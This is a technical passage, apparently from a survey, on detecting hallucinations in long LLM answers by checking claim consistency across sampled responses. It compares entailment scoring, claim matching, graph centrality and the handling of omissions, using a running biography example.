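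What does differ is the averaging. SelfCheckGPT scores only the audited response. LUQ treats each of the m + 1 responses in turn as the audited one, computes its average support C, and combines the results:

U = (1/(m + 1)) Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢ)

With claims and yes-or-no verdicts, the average support is 0.75 for R0, 0.67 for R1, 0.67 for R2 and 0.78 for R3, so U is about 0.28. U measures how unsure the model is about Lindqvist, not how reliable R0 is. Even so, LUQ's correlation with the FActScore of the first response was 0.01 to 0.07 stronger than SelfCheckGPT's for all six models. Averaging over more comparisons probably reduces the noise.

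Leaving out the neutral label seems to be a mistake. When Bouchard and colleagues kept it and used the plain entailment probability, the AUROC for individual claims rose in all ten combinations of model and prompt set.

### The response must entail the claim

The test must check whether the response entails the claim, not whether the claim entails the response. R3 entails "Lindqvist won the Norell Prize in 1958", but that claim doesn't entail R3, which also gives a birth year and a profession. A single claim almost never entails a complete response, so the reversed test would give nearly every claim a support of 0.

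The direction also matters when responses differ in precision. A sample containing "born in March 1921" supports the claim "born in 1921", but one containing "born in the 1920s" does not. Vague claims are therefore supported more easily than precise ones. If R0 had dated the prize to "the mid-twentieth century", R1 and R3 would both support it, and the support fraction would rise from 1/3 to 2/3. A high fraction for a vague claim is little evidence for any precise version of it.

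Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, use one-way entailment differently. They study short answers and count a general answer toward every more specific answer that entails it, so "in the 1920s" adds weight to both "1921" and "1926". Their aim is to avoid counting a vague answer as a rival to a precise one. This method would be wrong for a support fraction, because a sample that gives only the decade is no evidence for the year.

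Contradiction, unlike entailment, should hold in both directions. Dong and colleagues measured a symmetry rate of 92.8% for contradiction in a widely used entailment model. A program that looks for contradictions should therefore always put the texts in the same order, or test both orders and average the results.

### When the sampled response is long

A complete response can be too long to work well as the premise for an entailment model. Zhang and colleagues suspected that long premises make these models less accurate, and the models also have an input limit. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, the version of SelfCheckGPT that uses an entailment model cuts its input at 512 tokens. At roughly four tokens for every three words, a 600-word sample takes 800 tokens, so the limit cuts off about the last third.

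Truncation makes order matter again. If one sample mentions the prize in its first paragraph and another mentions it only in its last, only the first sample can support the claim if truncation removes that last paragraph. Most of the biographies that Zhang and colleagues collected would fit within the limit, but a longer report would not.

One solution is to divide the sample into overlapping windows, test the claim against each window w and keep the highest result:

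P(y entails a) ≈ max over w of P(w entails a)

If each window holds three sentences and starts one sentence after the previous window, any two neighbouring sentences appear together in at least one window. Suppose a sample reads "She won the Norell Prize. The award came in 1958." Without overlap, a boundary could fall between these sentences, and neither window would entail the claim that she won the prize in 1958. Overlap also helps the model work out who "she" is, although later windows will still lack a name given only in the first paragraph.

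Every extra window is another chance for a false match. If the model wrongly accepts a claim in 2% of windows and these errors are independent, a sample with ten windows will wrongly support the claim 18% of the time. Windows should therefore be only as short as the model needs.

### Taking the best match for each claim

At its shortest, a window is a single sentence or claim. LUQ-Pair splits the sampled responses as well as the audited one and, for each sentence in the audited response, takes the highest entailment score that any sentence in the sample gives it. Written for units of any size, with B(yⱼ) as the list of units in sample j, the support is

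support(a) = (1/m) Σⱼ max over b in B(yⱼ) of P(b entails a)

Order has no effect here either, because the search covers the whole list, but this requires many more comparisons. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each variant's uncertainty score and FActScore in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | LUQ | LUQ-Pair | LUQ-Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.604 | −0.613 | −0.635 |
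| GPT-3.5 | −0.713 | −0.728 | −0.756 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −0.851 | −0.861 | −0.872 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | −0.738 | −0.761 | −0.796 |
| Tulu-2-70B | −0.776 | −0.805 | −0.836 |
| Vicuna-33B | −0.718 | −0.729 | −0.757 |

LUQ-Pair beat LUQ for all six models, but only by 0.01 to 0.03. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to its shorter premises. LUQ-Atomic did even better while keeping the long premises, although it used the same claim splitter as FActScore.

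Bouchard and colleagues got the opposite result in 2026. They compared the same two kinds of sentence score on biographies by five newer models, scoring only the audited response. For every model, matching single sentences gave a correlation with accuracy 0.08 to 0.23 lower than whole-response scoring did. The best matched score also had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.08 below the best whole-response score for finding false sentences in biographies. On science and geography, the two AUROCs were within 0.01 for four models, and the matched score's was 0.02 lower for the fifth.

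Length may explain part of the reversal. The newer biographies were less than half as long, so the entailment model handled complete responses well, and using shorter premises helped little.

LUQ-Pair's formula can give an unrelated sentence a high score because it leaves out the neutral probability. Suppose the model compares the 1958 claim with R1's sentence about chemistry and gives 2% to entailment, 97.5% to neutral and 0.5% to contradiction. The score is then 0.02/0.025, or 0.8, whereas the plain entailment probability would be only 0.02. R1's sentence about 1961 correctly scores near 0, but LUQ-Pair takes the maximum score, which comes from the chemistry sentence, so R1 appears to support the 1958 claim.

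Bouchard and colleagues also tested the maximum non-contradiction score across a sample's sentences. This has the same flaw even more clearly, because almost any sample contains some sentence that doesn't contradict the claim.

This can't be the whole explanation, because matching also lowered the correlation by 0.01 to 0.12 when Bouchard and colleagues used plain entailment. Their sentences contained about five claims each, and a sample may spread those claims over several sentences. The whole sample then entails the audited sentence, even though no single sentence in it does. Matching individual claims with each other would avoid much of this problem, but they left that version out because of its cost.

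### Similar claims can disagree

Another approach uses embeddings or BERTScore to find the most similar claim, then compares the two. For "won the Norell Prize in 1958", the most similar claim in R1 is "won the Norell Prize in 1961". This is the correct match because both claims give a year for the same prize, but the years differ.

Finding the corresponding claim and judging whether the two agree are separate steps. A method that uses similarity as the score will count two similar but contradictory claims as strong support, and the better it is at finding counterparts, the more of these conflicts it will miss. The version of SelfCheckGPT that scores each sentence against its most similar counterpart works this way. A safer method uses similarity only to choose the counterpart, then uses an entailment model to judge whether the two claims agree.

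Separating the steps also gives more information. LUQ-Pair takes its maximum over entailment scores, so even when it works as intended, it shows only that neither R1 nor R2 supports the year. A two-step method labels R1 as a contradiction and can show the competing date. In R2, the most similar claim might be the one about teaching in Oslo, which has nothing to do with a prize. The method therefore needs a minimum similarity, below which it reports that the claim has no match.

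### Using a partner once or several times

Best matching allows several claims to share a partner. *One-to-one assignment* forbids this. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ActReview*, use it to evaluate a system that writes peer reviews. The system lists weaknesses of a research paper, and the evaluation compares this list with a reference list. For Sᵢⱼ, the similarity of generated claim i and reference claim j, they choose the set of pairs M with the largest total:

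M* = arg max over M of Σ Sᵢⱼ, summed over the pairs (i, j) in M

Each claim may appear in at most one pair. Unpaired generated claims count as over-generation, and unpaired reference claims count as under-generation. Ma and colleagues introduced the matching step because joining each list of claims into one text could reward a system for writing extra claims or penalize it for using a different order.

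The same evaluation uses best matching for the revision suggestions that accompany the weaknesses. It takes each generated suggestion's highest similarity to any reference suggestion and averages these values. A system could raise its score by repeating one good suggestion three times, which one-to-one assignment would prevent.

For sampled responses, whether one-to-one assignment or best matching works better depends on how the method judges agreement. R1's sentence "She was born in Bergen, in 1921" supports two of R0's claims. If R1 is divided into its three sentences, one-to-one assignment must leave one of R0's four claims unmatched, so R1 may appear to omit the birth year or birthplace. Best matching allows both claims to be matched to the same sentence.

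Reusing a sample claim for several matches causes errors when similarity is used to measure agreement. Suppose an audited response says that Lindqvist won the prize in 1958 and again in 1963, and a sample mentions only 1958. Both claims are very similar to the sample's single claim, so best matching by similarity would count both as supported. An entailment model would reject the second, because winning in 1958 doesn't entail winning in 1963. Reuse is therefore safe when matches are judged by entailment, and one-to-one assignment mostly adds errors.

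One-to-one assignment can also pair unrelated claims. If every similarity is above zero, the assignment with the largest total matches every claim in the shorter list. R0 and R2 have four claims each and share three, so the method also pairs the two left over, one about the prize and one about teaching in Oslo. The problem is milder for Ma and colleagues, whose reference lists average only 1.37 claims. A biography with 25 claims could produce many more forced pairs.

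### One claim spread over two

Sometimes a claim follows only from several others combined. A sample might contain the claims "Lindqvist won the Norell Prize once" and "The Norell Prize went to a chemist from Bergen in 1958, its only winner from that city". Neither entails "Lindqvist won the Norell Prize in 1958", but the two together do, given her profession and birthplace. More often, one sentence mentions the prize and the next gives its year. Best matching misses the support in both cases, but testing the claim against the whole response or a suitable window can find it.

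A method that needs explicit pairs can instead retrieve the two or three most similar claims and join them into one premise. The premise stays short, and the entailment model can combine facts from all of them.

Ma and colleagues automatically matched reviewers' criticisms with the passages in which authors answered them. Compared with human annotation of 794 criticisms, the matching had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.93. Most errors came from long paragraphs that answered several criticisms at once, replies that used different terms from the criticism, and generic replies. Dong and colleagues tested only short answers. They warn that claims in long responses may be split, merged or restated, and leave matching those claims to future work.

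### Earlier work on summaries

Summarization researchers faced the same problem. The Pyramid method (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) scores a summary by the content it shares with human-written reference summaries. It matches individual propositions rather than whole sentences, because one sentence may contain some propositions that agree with the references and others that don't.

In *Summary-Source Proposition-level Alignment*, Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2020) trained a model, SuperPAL, to link each proposition in a summary to the propositions in the source documents that convey the same information. Comparing propositions instead of whole sentences can make matches easier to detect. In one example, two sentences about a lawsuit had a word-overlap score of 25, but the matching propositions inside them scored 50. In another pair, one text said that a US House resolution had criticized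 the regime of Hun Sen, Cambodia's leader, and the other mentioned criticism of Cambodia's leader in Congress. Comparing only the propositions raised that score just from 20 to 21, because the wording was too different.

SuperPAL uses a language model trained first on entailment and then on 23,492 aligned and 219,772 unaligned pairs of propositions. Ernst and colleagues chose 22% of the unaligned pairs for having a BERTScore above 0.89, so the model had to learn that very similar propositions can convey different information.

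Even so, aligned claims don't always agree. One pair in their data is the statement that the euro would go into effect on 1 January 1999 and the statement that mass printing of euro banknotes would start at the beginning of 1999. The two share a subject and a date, but neither entails the other. When Ernst and colleagues checked 80 of the aligned pairs by hand, 11% were errors.

Their test set also contains more links (312) than summary propositions (238). Each summary covered several documents that could repeat the same fact, so the extra links don't mean that single claims often split in two.

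Finding partners is hard for people too. In six topics that an expert annotated in full, the crowdsourced process, which began with an automatic filter, recovered 76% of the expert's links. *Controlled Text Reduction* (2022) later used SuperPAL to mark the parts of a document that its summary covers, accepting links with a probability of at least 0.5. Measured against human markings, precision was 66% and recall was 68%. News articles and their summaries differ more in length and style than two samples from one model, so matching samples may be easier. But matching errors carry over into the support fraction, where a missed partner looks the same as an omission.

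### What a support fraction leaves out

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts hallucinations by whether the model repeats them across samples and whether it gives their tokens a high probability. Its experiments cover only short answers. For long ones, Chauhan proposes measuring each claim's consistency as the share of samples that contain a matching or entailed claim, but lists aligning paraphrased and reordered claims as an open problem.

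Measuring this share is a less open problem than Chauhan suggests, because a claim can be tested against the whole sample without alignment. Chauhan's other measure, the probability the model assigned to a claim, does require alignment, because a method must locate the words that express the claim, and these differ between samples. Alignment also matters to anyone correcting the answer, because only the link to R1's claim shows that the competing year is 1961.

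## Merging the claims of all answers into one list

The methods described so far take the claims of the audited response and look for them in the samples. The alternative is to split every response into claims, merge those with the same meaning into one list, and record which responses entail each claim. In the running example, this list includes the year 1961 and the teaching in Oslo, although R0 mentions neither.

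Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) developed a method of this kind in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*. The language model under test performs all three steps:

1. It writes one response at temperature 0 and four or nine more at temperature 1.
2. It splits five of the responses into claims and merges the five lists one at a time. The first response's claims start the merged list. A claim from a later response joins only if no claim already on the list entails it.
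3. It compares every response with every claim on the list and answers yes or no to whether the response supports the claim.

Each yes becomes a link between a response and a claim. The links form a *bipartite graph*, a network with two kinds of nodes in which every link joins one kind to the other.

### Scoring claims by their place in the graph

A *centrality score* measures how well connected a node is. The simplest, degree centrality, counts a claim's links. Dividing this count by the number of responses gives a support fraction. This fraction also counts the audited response, so the 1958 claim gets 2/4 instead of 1/3. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) notes that degree centrality equals LUQ-Atomic's score for a claim if both estimate entailment in the same way.

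Closeness centrality also takes account of distance. A claim is one step from each response that entails it and two steps from any other claim in those responses. With m responses and n claims, Bouchard and colleagues define it as

closeness = (m + 2(n − 1)) / (sum of distances to all other nodes)

The numerator is the smallest possible sum, so a claim that every response entails scores 1. The Lindqvist responses give six distinct claims, so the numerator is 4 + 2 × 5 = 14.

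| Claim | Responses linked | Sum of distances | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1921 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Trained as a chemist | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Born in Bergen | 3 | 16 | 0.875 |
| Won the Norell Prize in 1958 | 2 | 22 | 0.636 |
| Won the Norell Prize in 1961 | 1 | 24 | 0.583 |
| Taught in Oslo | 1 | 24 | 0.583 |

The 1958 claim, for example, is one step from R0 and R3 and three steps from R1 and R2. It is two steps from the birth year, the profession and the birthplace, which also appear in R0, and four steps from the other two claims.

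Closeness ranks the claims exactly as counting their links does. If every two responses share at least one claim, as they do here, the sum of distances is

3m + 4(n − 1) − 2(d + c)

Here d is the number of responses linked to the claim, and c is the number of other claims that appear with it in at least one response. A claim found in more responses usually appears alongside more claims, so d and c tend to rise together. This helps explain why closeness often adds little beyond counting responses.

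The two can differ when some responses are longer than others. Suppose R2 also included the year Lindqvist retired and a spouse's name. The claim about teaching in Oslo, stated once, would then score 0.64, while the claim about the 1958 prize, stated twice, would score 0.60. The Oslo claim would rank higher only because it came from a longer response.

In the original example, the claim about 1961 and the claim about teaching in Oslo tie, even though two responses contradict the first and none contradicts the second. The graph records only entailment, so it treats contradiction and omission the same way.

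### How closeness compares with counting

Jiang and colleagues tested their scores on 100 people from the FActScore collection and 100 varied subjects from PopQA, a set of questions about entities with Wikipedia pages. GPT-4-Turbo graded the claims against Wikipedia. The table gives AUROCs for individual claims.

| Model and number of responses | Biographies: counting | Biographies: closeness | PopQA: counting | PopQA: closeness |
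|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 5 | 0.835 | 0.892 | 0.758 | 0.792 |
| GPT-3.5, 10 | 0.852 | 0.898 | 0.789 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4, 5 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.744 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4, 10 | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.771 | 0.800 |
| Llama-3-70B, 5 | 0.801 | 0.857 | 0.735 | 0.772 |
| Llama-3-70B, 10 | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.756 | 0.784 |

Closeness beat counting in every row, by 0.016 to 0.057. The other centrality scores did worse. In every row, counting beat betweenness, which measures how many shortest paths pass through a claim, and eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to well-connected neighbours. PageRank, which is based on a random walk through the graph, beat counting only on GPT-3.5's biographies.

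Closeness probably does better than counting partly because it breaks ties. With five responses, counting can give a claim only a few different scores, so many claims tie, and closeness can separate them. Its lead was smaller with ten responses than with five in all six comparisons, as one would expect if ties mattered. But breaking ties at random would not raise the AUROC on average, so the distances must add some information.

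Jiang and colleagues found that false claims tend to lie further from other claims than true ones do. They also scored a fixed set of claims while varying how many responses contributed to the merged list, and accuracy improved as the list grew. However, closeness and counting were nearly equal on a third dataset, Natural Questions, where the differences ranged from −0.008 to 0.011 and the researchers reported more grading errors.

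The 2026 comparison by Bouchard and colleagues found that closeness had no consistent advantage over counting. Their version of counting averages entailment probabilities, so two claims seldom get the same score. They also tested only claims from the audited response, whereas Jiang and colleagues tested the whole merged list. Either difference could explain the weaker result.

Centrality can't reveal errors that a model repeats, so *GRACE* (2026), which builds on this method, adds external sources and expert checks.

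### False merges and missed merges

A *false merge* puts claims with different meanings in one group, and a *missed merge* leaves equivalent claims in separate groups. Both errors do the most harm when a method measures a claim's support by the size of its group.

Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024) use group sizes in this way in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*. They sample 50 answers, treat each sentence as a claim, group the sentences by their embeddings and keep the large groups. Grouping the Lindqvist claims by embeddings would probably put 1958 and 1961 together, because they differ only in the year. The prize would then have three mentions out of four, as many as Bergen, and the conflict over the year would be hidden. The method also represents each group by its longest sentence, so the final answer could give the less common year.

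Failing to merge matching claims makes a claim that is consistent across responses look rare. Suppose two responses call Lindqvist a chemist, the other two describe training in chemistry, and the method puts these statements in separate groups. Each group has two members, so Lindqvist's profession looks as doubtful as the 1958 prize.

These errors can also affect training. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) scores a model's responses by whether their claims fall in large or small groups, then trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. A false merge could therefore reward a response for a claim that other responses contradict.

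The method by Jiang and colleagues is less vulnerable to merging errors because it checks every response against every claim after merging. A missed merge leaves two entries for Lindqvist's profession, but each still gets all four links. If the model wrongly drops 1961 as a duplicate of 1958, the list loses the competing year, but the 1958 claim still gets only the two links it should have.

The result can still depend on the order of merging, because the test for duplicates works in one direction. Suppose one response contains "won the Norell Prize in 1958" and another only "won the Norell Prize". If the specific claim comes first, the list leaves out the general one because the specific claim entails it. If the general claim comes first, the list keeps both. The shorter list no longer shows that R1 agrees about the prize and disagrees only about the year. Starting with the audited response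 at least ensures that all its claims stay on the list.

### Checking merges with entailment

A two-way entailment test can prevent many false merges. The system in *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) merges claims from several news articles before summarising them. It groups claims by embedding similarity, then merges two claims only if each entails the other. Without this check, the share of merged pairs that belonged together fell from 90% to 71%.

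Guan's system also adds conflict links between contradictory claims. A link between the claims giving 1958 and 1961 would show that the responses disagree about the year, whereas no response disputes the teaching in Oslo. To save computation, the system checks for contradictions only between similar claims that it did not merge and between claims that share a name or number.

*Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) used embeddings to group claims from tweets, but human reviewers had to correct many of the groups. They moved misplaced claims, split broad groups and merged duplicates, which reduced the number of groups from 1,022 to 594 for tweets about US elections and from 442 to 237 for tweets about the football World Cup. These figures may overstate the problem for responses sampled from one model, which vary less in wording than tweets by many people.

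Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of claim grouping in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, which studies how varied the claims in language models' answers are. They collected 1.7 million responses from 27 models on 155 topics and split them into 70 million claims. Their method groups the claims one at a time. For each new claim, it uses embeddings to find the six most similar earlier claims, then tests each for two-way entailment with the new one. The new claim joins the group of its best match, or starts a new group if none passes.

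Searching for neighbours first greatly reduces the number of entailment checks. Eleven responses with 25 claims each contain 275 claims, and testing every pair in both directions would take 75,350 checks. Testing only six neighbours per claim takes at most 3,300. Wright and colleagues chose six after a trial with 50,000 claims and ten neighbours per claim, in which 98.4% of the matches were among the first six.

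They had a language model rate a sample of the groups from 1 to 5 and judge whether similar claims left ungrouped should have been included. The table compares their method with grouping by embeddings alone.

| Grouping method | Group quality (out of 5) | Ungrouped claims that belonged in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, then two-way entailment | 4.17 | 13.79% |
| Embeddings alone | 3.48 | 0.4% |

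The entailment check makes groups more coherent but misses more claims that belong in them. Wright and colleagues did not fully tune the embedding method, so a better setting might narrow the gap.

The quality rating can also be high when claims in a group conflict. A group earns a 5 if all its claims share at least one piece of information. "Won the Norell Prize in 1958" and "won the Norell Prize in 1961" share the fact that Lindqvist won, so a group containing both could earn a 5. A rating of 4.17 therefore doesn't show that the method keeps contradictory details apart.

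Wright and colleagues also measured variety by the average cosine similarity between whole responses. The claim groups showed more variety when models could use search results and less in larger models, but the average cosine showed neither difference.

### Replacing centrality with structural entropy

*SeSE* uses a similar graph but takes its claims only from the response generated at temperature 0, so it needs no merging. It scores claims by *structural entropy*, based on the number of bits needed to describe a random walk along the graph's links. An algorithm arranges the claims and responses in a tree of nested groups that makes this number as small as it can. The score of a claim adds one term for each group α on the path from the whole graph down to the claim:

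SeSE(claim) = −Σ (g_α / vol) log₂(V_α / V_parent)

Every link has two ends, one at a response and one at a claim. V_α is the number of link ends in group α, V_parent is the number in the group one level up, and vol is the number in the whole graph. g_α is the number of links between group α and the rest of the graph. Low scores are supposed to indicate claims in a densely linked core, and high scores doubtful claims at the edge.

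The printed formula doesn't always give this order. In a tree with no intermediate groups, a claim with a share p of all link ends scores −p log₂ p, which rises with p until p reaches about 0.37. R0's four claims have nine links to the three samples, which makes 18 link ends. The birth year, with three links, scores 0.43, while the 1958 prize, with one, scores 0.23, so the better-supported claim looks more doubtful. Placing R3 and the prize in one group and everything else in another changes the scores to 0.41 and 0.35, but the birth year still scores higher.

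In the published tests, SeSE still outperformed closeness and three other centrality scores on answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The code may differ from the formula, so anyone implementing the method should first use claims known to be true or false to check whether higher scores go with true or false claims.

*SeSE* also compares ways of deciding whether a response entails a claim, using Gemini 3 Flash's answers about PopQA subjects. BERTScore and a standard entailment model did poorly as judges, while GPT-5 was not notably better than the cheaper GPT-5-mini. The choice of judge affects every method that uses entailment to link responses to claims, including simple counting. But the comparison used answers from only one model on one dataset, and Bouchard and colleagues got good results with a standard entailment model on biographies.

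### Claims found only in other samples

In the experiments by Bouchard and colleagues, the merged list was about three times as long as the list from a single response. Any one response therefore lacked roughly two thirds of the merged claims, and the average claim appeared in about a third of the responses.

Some of these extra claims, such as the competing year 1961, help check the audited response. Others could make the answer more complete. When Thirukovalluru and colleagues combined the common content of 50 ChatGPT answers to ambiguous questions, the combined answers included 44% of the expected short answers, up from 37%, but were almost twice as long.

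A claim found in only one sample has little support, so including every claim on the list would also add errors. Jiang and colleagues built new answers from the merged list instead of from one response's claims. This let them include more claims at a given accuracy, but it lowered the highest accuracy they could reach.

The list is more useful for finding common claims that the audited response lacks. If R3 were the audited response, its three claims would have support fractions of 3/3, 3/3 and 1/3, but these scores would not show that R3 omits the birthplace. The merged list shows that all three other responses give the birthplace as Bergen.

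## Treating claims that a sample leaves out

Closeness centrality doesn't distinguish a claim that other responses contradict, such as the 1961 prize, from one that they only omit, such as the teaching in Oslo. To tell them apart, a method must record whether each sample supports, contradicts or omits the claim. An entailment model's neutral label roughly corresponds to an omission.

It isn't always clear whether a response contradicts a claim or only omits it. Luo and colleagues give the example of one response that names Darren Aronofsky as a co-writer of the film *Black Swan* and another that lists three writers without him. The second response contradicts the claim if its list is meant to be complete, and otherwise only omits it.

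### Mention and agreement

Suppose that, of m samples, e support a claim and c contradict it. The support fraction is then the product of two quantities:

e/m = ((e + c)/m) × (e/(e + c))

The first factor is the *mention rate*, the share of samples that address the point. The second is the *agreement*, the share of those samples that support the claim. The table lists both for R0.

| Claim in R0 | Mention rate | Agreement | Support fraction |
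|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1921 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Born in Bergen | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| Trained as a chemist | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Won the Norell Prize in 1958 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Bergen and the year of the prize have the same mention rate. They differ only in agreement, which is 1 for Bergen and 1/2 for the year.

The fraction of samples that support a claim does not show whether the rest contradict it or leave it out. If three of ten samples support a claim, the fraction is 0.3 in either case. Agreement, which is the same fraction computed only over samples that mention the point, is 0.3 if the other seven contradict the claim and 1 if they never mention it. But agreement is unreliable when few samples mention the point and undefined when none does, so a method should report the counts as well.

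*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) uses GPT-4 to compare each claim with five alternative answers, scoring each answer 1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts the claim and 0 if it is unrelated. Averaging such scores over R0's three samples would give 2/3 for Bergen and 0 for the year of the prize. However, a claim would average 0 both when no sample mentions it and when equal numbers of samples support and contradict it.

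### When an omission is a sign of error

Manakul and colleagues argue that a statement found in no other sample is probably a hallucination. A model that invents a detail in one response is unlikely to generate it again. Other samples are also unlikely to contradict it. If R0 had included a false claim that Lindqvist kept bees, the other biographies would probably not mention beekeeping, so a method that looked only for contradictions would miss the error.

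A biography has room for only some of the facts a model has learned. The average claim in the merged lists appeared in only about a third of the responses, even though most claims were correct. Luo and colleagues point out that one answer to "Tell me about Einstein" may focus on his academic work and another on his personal life. Each would omit most of the other's claims without casting doubt on them.

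Both arguments can be right, because the meaning of an omission depends on how prominent the fact is. Let t be the chance that a sample mentions the point if the claim is true, and f the chance if it is false. If the samples are independent, k omissions change the odds that the claim is true as follows:

new odds = old odds × ((1 − t)/(1 − f))^k

Suppose the claim starts with a 75% chance of being true, or odds of 3 to 1. The table shows how omissions would change that chance.

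| Kind of claim | t | f | Omissions | New chance of being true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major achievement | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1 | 24% |
| Minor detail | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1 | 69% |
| Minor detail | 0.30 | 0.05 | 5 | 39% |
| Year of birth | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 75% |

If Lindqvist had won a major prize, nearly every biography would mention it, so one omission is strong evidence against the claim. One omission of a minor detail is weak evidence, but several together are stronger. Omitting the year of birth isn't evidence either way, because biographies usually give a year whether or not the model has learned the right one. If the year were wrong, it would show up as a contradiction, with another sample giving a different year.

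The prompt also affects how informative an omission is. Luo and colleagues compared a general request for a short biography with one that specified what to include, such as birth and education. The more specific prompts generally gave stronger correlations between uncertainty and accuracy. If the prompt asks for a birthplace, a sample is less likely to omit it just to save space.

### Three scores for a neutral pair

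An entailment model gives probabilities for entailment (pₑ), contradiction (p_c) and neutral (pₙ), which add up to 1. The three common ways to turn these into a confidence score differ mainly in how they treat pₙ. The table applies each one to a pair of texts for which pₙ is close to 1, then repeats the calculation with pₑ and p_c swapped.

| Score | Formula | pₑ = 0.03, p_c = 0.01, pₙ = 0.96 | pₑ = 0.01, p_c = 0.03, pₙ = 0.96 |
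|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | pₑ | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Non-contradiction | 1 − p_c | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Ratio without neutral | pₑ/(pₑ + p_c) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The entailment score counts an omission as almost no support, while non-contradiction counts it as almost full support. Swapping the small entailment and contradiction probabilities barely changes either score, but it lowers the ratio from 0.75 to 0.25. A difference of 0.02 that may be only noise therefore turns apparent support into apparent contradiction.

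LUQ uses this ratio. Zhang and colleagues drop the neutral label because, they argue, neutral sentences generally don't affect a response's overall accuracy. But each neutral pair still gets a score, which depends on two tiny probabilities and counts as much in the average as the score from a clear verdict.

The ratio resembles agreement, e/(e + c), and would work more like it if the probabilities were added up across samples before dividing:

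agreement ≈ Σ pₑ / (Σ pₑ + Σ p_c)

Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the 1958 claim:

| Sample | pₑ | p_c | pₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, which contradicts it | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| R2, which omits it | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| R3, which supports it | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Averaging the three ratios gives 0.59, and swapping R2's two small probabilities lowers this to 0.42. Adding up the probabilities before taking the ratio gives 0.51 before the swap and 0.50 after it, close to the true agreement of 1/2. This method still fails when every sample omits the claim, because the sums then contain only noise.

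Methods with the same name can treat omissions differently. The original entailment version of SelfCheckGPT uses the ratio, so the first neutral pair above adds 0.25 to a sentence's hallucination score before averaging. The version in *OpenHalDet* uses the plain contradiction probability, so the same pair adds only 0.01, and an invented detail that every sample omits gets a low score. SelfCheckGPT's prompt version penalizes omissions as much as contradictions, because a "no" from the language model adds 1 in either case.

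### Ranking claims and ranking answers

The entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities add up to 1, so non-contradiction equals pₑ + pₙ. This score differs from the entailment score only in counting the neutral probability as support. Comparing the two scores therefore tests whether omissions should lower confidence.

Bouchard and colleagues made this comparison on five models and two sets of prompts. The entailment score had a higher AUROC for finding false claims than non-contradiction in all ten combinations, as it did against the ratio. Its lead over non-contradiction was 0.06 to 0.09 on biographies and 0.03 to 0.08 on the science and geography prompts.

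Averaging the claim scores to rank whole answers changed the result. Entailment still had the stronger correlation with accuracy for every model on biographies, but non-contradiction did on science and geography. The table shows both results for the science and geography prompts.

| Model | Claims, AUROC: entailment | Claims, AUROC: non-contradiction | Answers, correlation: entailment | Answers, correlation: non-contradiction |
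|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

On the same answers, counting omissions as doubt helped find false claims but made it harder to tell which answers were more accurate.

One possible reason is that the mention rate depends on the subject as well as on accuracy. Suppose one answer describes a mountain with a long and varied history. Samples include different facts, so the mention rate is only 0.4, but 0.95 of the samples that mention a claim agree with it. For a second answer, on a narrower subject, the mention rate is 0.6 and the agreement rate is 0.75. Average support is the product of the two rates, 0.38 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second, so the less consistent answer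 ranks higher. Non-contradiction, which is 1 minus the share of samples that contradict a claim, is 0.98 for the first answer and 0.85 for the second, so it ranks the first answer higher.

The science and geography answers didn't vary more in content than the biographies, which makes this explanation harder to accept. For science and geography, the merged list was 2.2 to 3.1 times as long as the list from one answer, depending on the model, compared with 2.6 to 3.2 times for biographies. The mention rate could still vary more from one subject to another for reasons unrelated to accuracy, but these averages can't show whether it did.

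The way the researchers graded accuracy may also favour the entailment score. They instructed the grader to reject any claim that went beyond the Wikipedia article, even if nothing in the article contradicted it. A true but obscure detail may be missing from both the article and the samples. The grader then marks it as wrong, and the entailment score is counted as correct for rating it as doubtful. This should happen less often when the article is long, as it was for all the science and geography subjects. The entailment score's lead in finding false claims was smaller on those subjects for every model, though this could have other causes.

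An omission is also easier to interpret when each unit contains a single fact, because a sentence with five claims can fail the entailment test when a sample leaves out just one of them. When Bouchard and colleagues averaged sentence scores instead of claim scores, non-contradiction ranked even the biographies better than entailment did for four of the five models, though sometimes only slightly.

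### Skipping or splitting neutral sentences

AGSC, the method by Luo and colleagues, deals with neutral sentences before computing a score. They distinguish between sentences that are neutral because they are irrelevant and sentences that are neutral because they mix supported and unsupported facts. The method works as follows:

1. It samples five responses, audits the first and compares each of its sentences with the other four responses.
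2. It averages the three probabilities over those four responses. If entailment or contradiction has the highest average, it keeps the sentence whole.
3. If neutral has the highest average, it computes the gap between the averages for entailment and contradiction. If the gap is more than 0.1, it splits the sentence into atomic claims. Otherwise it skips the sentence.
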